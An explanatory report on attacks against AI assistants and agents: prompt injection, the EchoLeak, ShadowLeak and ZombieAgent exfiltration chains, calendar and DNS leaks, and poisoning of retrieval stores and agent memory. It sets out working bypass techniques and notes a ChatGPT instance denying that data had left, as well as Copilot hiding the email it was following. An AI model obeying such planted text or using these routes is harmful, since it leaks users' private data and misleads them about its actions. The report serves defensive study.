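# Security risks of generative and agentic AI: data leakage, tool misuse and compromised model components

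## How generative and agentic AI systems work, and where attackers get in

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. Most systems that write text use a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as an email program or a file store, and acts on what the tools return. Companies use agents to answer email, write software and search their own records.

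These systems read text from strangers, have access to private accounts, and consist largely of models and packages that other people made. Older software has all three problems in some form. The new problem is that an ordinary English sentence in an email or web page can work as a command, and the model cannot reliably tell whose command it is.

### One request through an office assistant

Suppose a company has connected an assistant to its staff's mail, calendars and shared files. An employee types, "When does the Harlow order arrive? Put it in my calendar."

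1. The assistant's developer wrote its system instructions in advance. They set out the assistant's job and its limits, and a list of the available tools comes with them.
2. The employee supplies the request.
3. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, looks for documents that bear on the request and adds them. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A common method turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and picks the stored texts whose numbers lie closest. Here the harness finds two emails from the supplier and a page of the delivery schedule.
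4. The model receives all of this as its context window (everything it gets at one time) and produces output. In this case the output is a tool call, a structured request that names the calendar tool and gives a date and a title.
5. The harness decides whether to allow the call, carries it out with the employee's own access rights, and gets a result back: a new entry, or perhaps a clash with another meeting.
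6. The harness adds that result to the context window and runs the model again. The next output may be another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

The developer and the employee wrote their parts on purpose, but the retrieved documents and tool results can come from anyone who can email the company or edit a page the assistant reads.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application runs the operation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result added. In Anthropic's interface, that result is sent inside a user message. Because the application carries out every action, it is where a developer can put a firm limit on actions.

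Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop in one line:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The agent's action at step *t* is sampled from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory so far (every earlier action and its result) and the agent's stored memory. In one example, a cooking assistant finds a recipe and orders the ingredients. The user is an authenticated source and a recipe blog is not, but the blog's text enters the trajectory and so helps determine the next action. The formula doesn't give the user's words more weight than the blog's, so any such weighting has to come from the model's training or from checks outside the model.

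### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Developers label the parts of a model's input. In the format OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, the system text, the developer's instructions, the tool list, the user's question, the tool call and its result all become one string, with special tokens marking where each message begins and what role it has. The roles are ranked from system text at the top to tool results at the bottom, so the model should ignore an instruction in a tool result if it conflicts with a higher-ranked message. But the model has only been trained to follow this ranking, and no separate program enforces it.

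The habit depends heavily on style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the role of a passage. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put the users' text from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, it should have stopped registering as user text almost entirely. Across four open models, it still registered as 76–88% "user".

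In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the strength of this effect in the largest commercial models is unknown. Most of the models they attacked ignored plain, familiar injections nearly every time, which Ye and colleagues attribute to memorised attack patterns. How far such resistance can go is still disputed.

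### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases had a problem that looks similar, and parameterised queries fix it. A carelessly written website builds a command in SQL, a database language, by pasting a visitor's input into prepared text. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command can end the data early, and the database executes the rest. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot, so the database never treats the text as SQL.

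*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that security professionals draw the wrong lesson from the similarity between the two attacks. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate's data becomes an instruction, as in SQL injection. But a language model has no separate place for data, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. Filters, extra training and markings around the data are all attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it.

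The "worse" in David C's title refers partly to history. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. David C fears the same sequence as companies put generative AI into most of their applications, and this time there may be no fix equivalent to the parameterised query. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider leaving language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

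His claim is about current models, and some researchers treat the missing boundary as a design choice that they can change. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation and gave a way to estimate it without access to a model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) built a separation into the architecture by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that a word in a document enters the network in a different form from the same word in an instruction. Models with this change scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training. That is encouraging, but it does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

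### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he meant the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context, but that many people have since used the term for almost any trick on a chatbot.

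Siu and colleagues classify prompt injections by whose instruction the agent follows. In direct prompt injection, an authorised user enters text that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, as when an employee persuades the office assistant to show salaries despite its developer's rule against it. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from a source with no right to give one, such as the sender of an email, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The wording alone is not enough to determine whether an instruction is an attack. An employee may want the assistant to follow a checklist in a colleague's document, and a filter that blocks every document containing instructions would block that document too.

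Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to break the rules its maker trained into it, for example by producing a recipe for napalm. Willison distinguishes it from prompt injection because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it puts their own users at risk. However, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A product sold as protection against "prompt injection" may therefore address only one of the two.

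Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that when a model retrieves documents, an attacker can also inject prompts indirectly, by placing instructions in text the model is likely to retrieve. They showed that hidden text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had its sidebar open on that page. They also described delivering instructions by email, in text that a user copies and pastes, and through a short first injection that makes the model fetch a longer one.

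Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, a strong claim when most chatbots could do little beyond generating text. They expected attacks on assistants that read mail, open personal data and send messages. In 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack, named EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

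Injected text does harm because the agent holds access that the attacker lacks. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named that file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write there.

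Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and could not keep the two authorities separate. No single line of code was at fault. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

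The office assistant is in the compiler's position because it acts with the employee's rights while reading a stranger's text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers cannot make an equivalent repair inside the model, and he recommends using ordinary software to constrain what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is a version of least privilege, the old principle of giving a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

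An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In the office assistant example, a stranger could send the employee an email containing an instruction to look up the payroll file and put its figures into a web address on the stranger's server. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email, opens the file and loads the address, and the figures appear in the server's log.

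Removing any one of three elements stops the theft. If the assistant has no access to the payroll file or other private data, it has nothing worth stealing. If the harness keeps outside mail away from the model, the instruction never arrives. If the harness blocks every route to the outside, the model may still open the file, but the figures stay in the company. Even when the theft is blocked, a malicious email may still cause the assistant to produce a false summary or delete a file.

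Vendors tend to restrict how an assistant can send data out, because an assistant without private data or outside text is not much use. In June 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests by fixed rules. Finding every route by which data can leave is hard. Anthropic had let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had entered or that a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site with one for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out a user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

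### Three ways in

An attacker can target a system through the content it reads, the actions it can take, or the components it is built from. That content includes emails, web pages, stored documents and the agent's own memory.

What a system can do depends on its tools and permissions. An agent with too much access can cause damage by mistake, even with no attacker present. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that uses small servers to link agents to outside tools and data. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, so a user can assemble the whole trifecta without noticing.

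The components include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software packages around it, and often an AI gateway, which passes an organisation's requests to many model providers and stores the access keys for them. They also include skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An attack that reaches its victims through a component they trust and install is a supply-chain compromise. The harmful part of a skill does not have to be code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the firm Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of the skills it flagged in 2026, and found no skills with code that runs on installation among them.

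In practice one attack can use all three. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that searches for hotels in Berlin, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a software library that the post recommends. The blog post is something the agent read, the download is something it was able to do, and the library is now part of the system. Developers of conventional software choose its dependencies before release, when someone can check them, but agents pick up many of theirs while running.

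Security teams use a standard identifier, the CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), to make clear which publicly disclosed flaw they mean. The standard CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10, and 9 or above counts as critical.

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released a list that names kinds of failure in AI agents rather than single flaws. OWASP is a nonprofit-led community, and many security programmes use its Top 10 lists as a baseline. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present the new list as a shared language and link its entries to real incidents. EchoLeak falls under "agent goal hijack". Another entry, "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities", covers compromised or tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries and update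 channels, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

The entries overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list an attack on GitHub's MCP server under supply chain, while Willison uses the same attack to illustrate the trifecta. The server could read public issues that a stranger had filed, open private code, and publish what it found in a pull request, which is a public proposal to change the code.

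## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an attacker could email the employee and make Copilot send the attacker some of that material. They named the attack EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the employee did have to ask Copilot a question later.

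Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public material, reports that Aim privately disclosed the flaw in January and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Both companies went public on 11 June 2025. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a critical CVSS score of 9.3 (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the problem, that customers did not need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

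Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration against a real product, with no known victims. The claim to a "first" is fairly narrow. Earlier attacks had already stolen data through chatbots, but they either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or let the attacker extract only very restricted data.

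### How a picture's address carries data

A web address names a server, and it can also carry extra text for that server. Suppose a private document contains the door code K7Q2M, and an assistant's answer includes a picture with this invented address:

`pictures.example/logo.png?ref=K7Q2M`

To show the picture, the browser sends the request to the server at pictures.example, including the part after the question mark. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so whoever runs this one can read K7Q2M in the log. The employee sees an ordinary logo, or a broken-image icon if the server returns nothing. A link can carry the same text, but someone has to click it.

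### The chain, one control at a time

The attack began with a long email from an outside address. It contained only text that looked like office business, with no attachment or malware, so the company's ordinary mail filter was unlikely to block it.

The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else. Ravia's team didn't know what the question would be, so they divided the email into sections on common subjects, such as onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each. If an employee asked how to book parental leave, Copilot could pull one of those sections into its context window along with the company's internal documents. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. Copilot violated the principle of least privilege at this step by mixing a stranger's email with confidential files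 when it answered an internal question.

Microsoft ran a classifier to detect instructions injected into incoming text, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). The classifier should have kept the email from reaching the model, but Aim's researchers got past it by writing the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Many legitimate emails also ask the recipient to gather information and send it somewhere. Ravia thinks the classifier's makers lacked good training examples because real injections vary so much in topic, tone and language.

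The model then followed the instructions to put the most sensitive item in its context into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with high privileges on behalf of a user who has few. Copilot's case is a newer example of Hardy's confused deputy. The email also asked the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons. Copilot normally names its sources, but it left this one out, so the employee had no sign that an outside email had shaped the answer.

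Next the address had to get past a filter on Copilot's output. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and pictures, and Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites before the employee could click them. A Markdown link usually has the address right after its text, but it can also have a short label there and give the address further down. The filter missed links written in this second form, though the attacker still needed the employee to click one. It also missed pictures written this way, and a browser tries to load a picture as soon as it appears, without a click.

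The last control was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load pictures. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked pictures from it. The list included many Microsoft domains, and Ravia's team searched these for a service that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second one, in Teams, did not require this. The browser requested the picture from Teams, and the Teams server requested it from the attacker's server, with the secret in the address. The policy worked as designed, since the browser contacted only a permitted domain, but it could not restrict the requests that domain's servers made.

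As far as Ravia knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, though Microsoft could have stopped it at several points. He says other assistants that retrieve documents share the same underlying design.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a repair and its bypass

EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to request the picture. A week after it became public, the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT that did not involve the browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. In Radware's test, the victim asked for research on the day's emails, one of which came from the attacker and contained instructions to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and open a web address containing them. An attacker can hide such instructions as white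 text on a white background.

The agent opened that address with its browsing tool, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Nothing appeared on the victim's screen, and the employer's network monitoring had no traffic to inspect. OpenAI limited which addresses ChatGPT could show pictures from, but Radware found no similar limit on which addresses the browsing tool could open.

Radware's first attempts failed. The agent recognised a plain request to send personal data as malicious, and when the researchers disguised the request, it still treated the unfamiliar destination address as suspicious. In the email that worked, the researchers claimed that the agent had full authorisation and blamed any failed attempt on the internet connection, so that the agent would try again. They also told it to encode the name and address before sending them, supposedly for security. According to Radware, the layer that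 carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

Radware reports that this succeeded 100% of the time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints the start of the same email and gives a success rate of 50%. Neither company says how many times it ran the test, and Radware had several versions of the email, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

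OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. To counter this kind of attack, it barred ChatGPT from adding to or changing any web address it opened. This rule looks strong because an attacker who writes an address before seeing the secret can't put the secret in it.

On 26 September, Radware reported a way around the rule, an attack it named ZombieAgent. The email supplies one prepared address for each letter and digit, and the agent opens the ones that spell out the data. No address contains anything private, but the attacker learns the data from which ones the agent opens. Ayush Paul's alphabet of links, which got data out of Claude, relied on the same idea. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes adding a separate set of addresses for each position to keep the characters in order.

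For the door code K7Q2M, the attacker needs 36 addresses (26 letters and 10 digits) for each of five positions:

$$36 \times 5 = 180 \text{ addresses}, \qquad 36^5 = 60{,}466{,}176 \text{ possible codes}$$

The agent opens five of the 180 links, and the server's log shows which of about 60 million possible codes those five represent. Leaking a long document this way would take many requests, but a password or a customer's name would take only a few. In another version of the attack, the agent sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address.

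OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, nearly twelve weeks after the report. The following month, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) described a different kind of rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and also applies it to searches in Deep Research.

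This rule blocks URLs that contain a secret, as well as prepared URLs that no crawler has seen. It may not stop an attacker who publishes the prepared pages and waits for the crawler to record them. Each page would then pass the test, and the agent could still spell out a word through its choice of pages. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks "through the URL itself" and treats the rule as one of several layers of defense.

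### Leaks through calendars, shared stores and generated files

Restricting web addresses does not stop data from leaving in other ways. In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, The Hacker News reported. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini reads the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. It then summarises the victim's private meetings, puts the summary in the description of a new event, and gives the victim a harmless reply.

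Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. Gemini made no request to an outside website, so a filter on links, pictures or outgoing traffic would not have stopped the leak. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The Hacker News also quotes a warning from another firm, Praetorian, that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to. Developers therefore have to know who can read each of these. The harness could require the user's approval before creating an event that outsiders can see, or make events private by default. Either measure would have revealed or contained the Gemini leak, but would add a step whenever someone arranges a meeting with a customer.

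ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate container, which should not be able to reach another account's container. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* described how Check Point Research, a security company's research group, got data from one container to another. Both containers could reach an internal store of software packages and attach notes to the items in it, and users could not see these notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT picked up the attacker's instructions from the store, read the victim's Gmail through the connected account, and left the results where the attacker's own ChatGPT session could collect them. OpenAI has closed this path.

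The same group had earlier found a leak through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. ChatGPT's code environment could not open ordinary internet connections, but it could still look up names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that code in the environment could put data into the name it looked up, and the lookup would carry that data to a server run by the attacker. In one test, a custom version of ChatGPT posing as a doctor sent out a patient's name and the medical assessment it had made. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

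On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak researchers, who now work for Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. One used a picture, as EchoLeak had. In another, Copilot generated a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address with private data in it, and Microsoft's background systems opened the address while processing the file. In the third, Copilot ran Python code that got past the network limits on its sandbox and sent the data out directly. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

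### What the defences stop, and what they cost

The simplest fix for the EchoLeak route is to block automatic fetching. If the browser never loads external images in an answer, the attacker needs the user to click. Users lose images and previews, but this matters little in an assistant that mostly writes text. The block has to cover every program that shows the answer. PromptArmor points out that Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages, so an assistant that replies through either one can leak data as soon as it responds.

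The block also has to take effect before the browser requests the picture. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search in which the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft made any picture code in the answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the picture. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed. Users can then still watch the answer appear, though this is harder to build than a check on the finished text.

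Lists of permitted addresses have a poor record of preventing leaks in Copilot. The list that Ravia published in 2025 had 29 different entries, several of which covered every site under a domain. Bing was one of them. A year later SearchLeak used Bing's image search as its relay, as EchoLeak had used Teams, and ReLeak's picture attack then went through Bing as well. Microsoft seems to have closed particular routes without removing the general weakness, which is that a permitted domain may host a service that fetches any address it is given. Varonis advises companies to look for such services on their lists. A much shorter list would be safer, but pictures and icons from the company's own tools might stop loading.

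A short list of trusted sites is much more limiting for an agent that browses the web, because people want it to read unfamiliar sites. OpenAI gives this as one reason for not relying on such lists, along with the fact that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It is also concerned that frequent false alarms train people to click through warnings. OpenAI's own rule has some of the same drawbacks. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

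Keeping outside email out of retrieval works before the model reads the attacker's instructions. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest that an assistant search internal sources by default and include outside ones only when the user asks. This is the only one of these defences that doesn't require the developer to find every route by which data can leave, so it would also have protected against routes that nobody had discovered in 2025.

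The rule would make the assistant much less useful, though. The employee who asked when the Harlow order would arrive needed the supplier's emails, and anyone who works in sales, purchasing or customer support needs outside mail too. A user could ask for outside mail each time, but then the attacker's email may come with it. To stay safe, the assistant would have to answer from the outside mail alone, without the internal delivery schedule, and the employee would have to combine the two. The rule also doesn't cover outside text that arrives another way, such as in a calendar invitation or a customer's document that a colleague has saved to a shared folder.

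A milder version keeps the outside email but marks it as untrusted, to signal that the model should not follow instructions in it. The user loses little, but the model can still ignore the marking. In a table of defences, Reddy and Gujral rate marking as insufficient to stop the final leak, and strict limits on what the browser may load as sufficient. The table also shows the internal-only default failing at that last step, which seems to conflict with their phrase "fails by design". They ran no experiments, so the ratings are informed judgements.

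EchoLeak did not violate document permissions, which limit how much an attack can take. Copilot retrieved only files that the employee had a right to read, then passed their contents to someone who had no such right. The attacker could get whatever was in Copilot's context window: the chat history, the retrieved documents, and details such as the user's name. SearchLeak exposed more, because the attacker could tell Copilot what to search for and so obtain anything the victim could open.

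Companies often give staff access to far more files than they use, and an assistant makes those files easy to search. Restricting access reduces the damage from any of these attacks, including ones that use a channel nobody has thought of yet. But it takes administrators' time, and employees will sometimes find that they, and therefore the assistant, can't open a file they need. People whose work requires sensitive files also remain exposed. A finance director's assistant, for example, has to read the company's accounts to be useful.

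## Planted text in document stores and agent memory

EchoLeak worked because Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email from the mailbox. The same kind of search can retrieve a false statement planted in a company wiki, a help page or an agent's own notes. The attacker can then do harm without stealing anything, because the assistant gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, and may keep doing so until someone finds and deletes the planted text.

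### How a few texts take over a search

The retriever compares the question's embedding, its list of numbers, with those of the stored texts. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and a text's embedding *d*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lists' lengths as vectors makes the score depend only on their directions, and a score of 1 means they point the same way. The retriever ranks all the texts by score and passes the top *k* to the model.

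Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, "How long do I have to return an order?", and the question's embedding is (3, 4). The returns policy, which allows 30 days, has the embedding (7, 24), so its score is

$$\frac{3\times 7+4\times 24}{5\times 25}=\frac{117}{125}=0.936$$

Someone has added three short texts to the help pages. Each repeats the question and then claims that the limit is seven days.

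| Text | Embedding | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text 1 | (20, 21) | 0.993 | – | 1 |
| Planted text 2 | (8, 15) | 0.988 | – | 2 |
| Planted text 3 | (5, 12) | 0.969 | – | 3 |
| Returns policy | (7, 24) | 0.936 | 1 | 4 |
| Refund FAQ | (15, 8) | 0.906 | 2 | 5 |
| Exchange form | (12, 5) | 0.862 | 3 | 6 |
| Warranty terms | (24, 7) | 0.800 | 4 | 7 |
| Delivery times | (1, 0) | 0.600 | 5 | 8 |

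If *k* is five, the model now reads three texts that give seven days and two that give 30. Two more planted texts with scores above 0.936 would push out both genuine ones. A million extra pages about other subjects would make no difference, because none would score high enough to reach the top five.

### PoisonedRAG

The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives each planted text two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's answer, because these aims can conflict. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as the first part, since no other text resembles it more closely. The second part is a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, which GPT-4 usually wrote in one to three attempts. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the passage reported that Tim Cook had left Apple to take the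 job.

Both parts matter. On Natural Questions, one of three standard sets of factual questions in the test, planting only the question got the text retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Planting only the false passage worked 69% of the time. With both parts, and five planted texts per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer at these rates:

| Question set | Honest texts in the database | Attack success rate |
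|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Each success rate is based on 100 questions. Five planted texts among millions could mislead the model because the retriever returned only five texts per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of those were planted. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, the success rate fell.

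The attack also assumes that the attacker can write to the database. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a crawler will collect, or having an insider add texts to a private store.

### Newer models and more realistic stores

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o mini, then expanded the database with more texts that contained the correct answer. In the original Natural Questions database, most questions bring up only one correct text, so planted texts have little competition.

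Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, made the search more realistic. Many working systems cut documents into chunks before embedding them, then choose the final few passages with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate. Chunking can separate the repeated question from the false claim, and rerankers rank a passage that answers the question above one that only resembles it.

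| PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2024 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| Repeat, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 62% |
| With more correct texts | GPT-4o mini | 11% |
| With many more correct texts | GPT-4o mini | 3% |
| Simple search, 2026 | GPT-4o | 88% |
| Chunking and reranking, 2026 | GPT-4o | 13% |

The 2024 figures therefore overstate the danger to a well-stocked document store with modern search. But an attacker can choose which question to target. A supplier's new bank details may be a better target than a shop's returns limit, because the limit appears in a dozen documents and the bank details in only one.

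Attackers can also adapt. Nie and colleagues wrote planted texts whose chunks each make sense alone, then tuned them against a reranker of the same family as the victim's. These texts succeeded 92% of the time in the system that had cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 13%. According to *Confundo* (2026), older attacks still work on documents too short for the system to split, so chunking gives less protection to a store full of brief notes or support tickets.

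The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) plants one text per question, worded as a correction claiming that the latest data confirm the false answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version against the enlarged databases, and it still succeeded 50% of the time with more correct texts and 20% with many more. It probably held up better than simple repetition because its wording gives the model a reason to disregard the correct texts.

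### False facts and injected instructions

All these texts make false statements, which affect only the answers and actions that depend on them, whereas an injected instruction can change an answer and also redirect an agent's tools. But a false statement contains no command for a filter to find. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would still repeat the false returns limit, because it is designed to answer from the documents.

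Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions to give a particular answer with planted false facts on Natural Questions. The instructions succeeded 62% of the time and the false facts 97%. A year later, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4o mini, with instructions succeeding 94% of the time and false facts 62%. The model and the set-up both changed, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. In both tests, the instructions only dictated an answer, so the rates provide little evidence about whether planted text could make an agent send an email.

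Planted instructions must be retrieved by the same search as other text before they can affect a model's answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate of an attack tuned to the retriever fell from 97% to 14% and then 10% as they added correct texts. Claude was the most resistant to planted text of the ten models they tested, so a model's training does matter.

### Agent memory

Many agents save notes or records of past tasks and search them when a new task begins. Yang and colleagues distinguish poisoning this memory from ordinary injection by how long the effect lasts. Text in a context window usually loses its effect when the session ends, while a poisoned memory can return in any later session.

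Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can plant such a memory just by using the agent. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each request with the reasoning that followed it, and later retrieve similar records as examples. All users share one memory. In a hospital system, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

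1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's records are now under B's number.
2. The agent writes this down as its first reasoning step, looks up patient B, and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent finds its earlier record, treats it as an example, and makes the same substitution with less prompting.
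4. Eventually the attacker asks a plain question with no explanation at all, and the agent saves a normal-looking question together with the false step.
5. A member of staff later asks about patient A. The agent retrieves these records and looks up patient B's prescription.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attacker's queries and followed it in 76.8% of later queries about the victim. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

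The memories started empty or nearly empty, which helped the attacker. When the number of queries from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on those hospital records fell from 69% to 31%. It stayed above 80% on a second set of hospital records and in the shop, so adding legitimate records doesn't reliably stop the attack.

A saved preference can have a wider effect than a saved example. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted rules such as "always use Tool X" in the memory of agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent could choose between a safe and a risky version of a tool, and its default rules favoured the safe one. Xu and colleagues cleared the conversation before each test task, so the planted rule could carry over only through memory.

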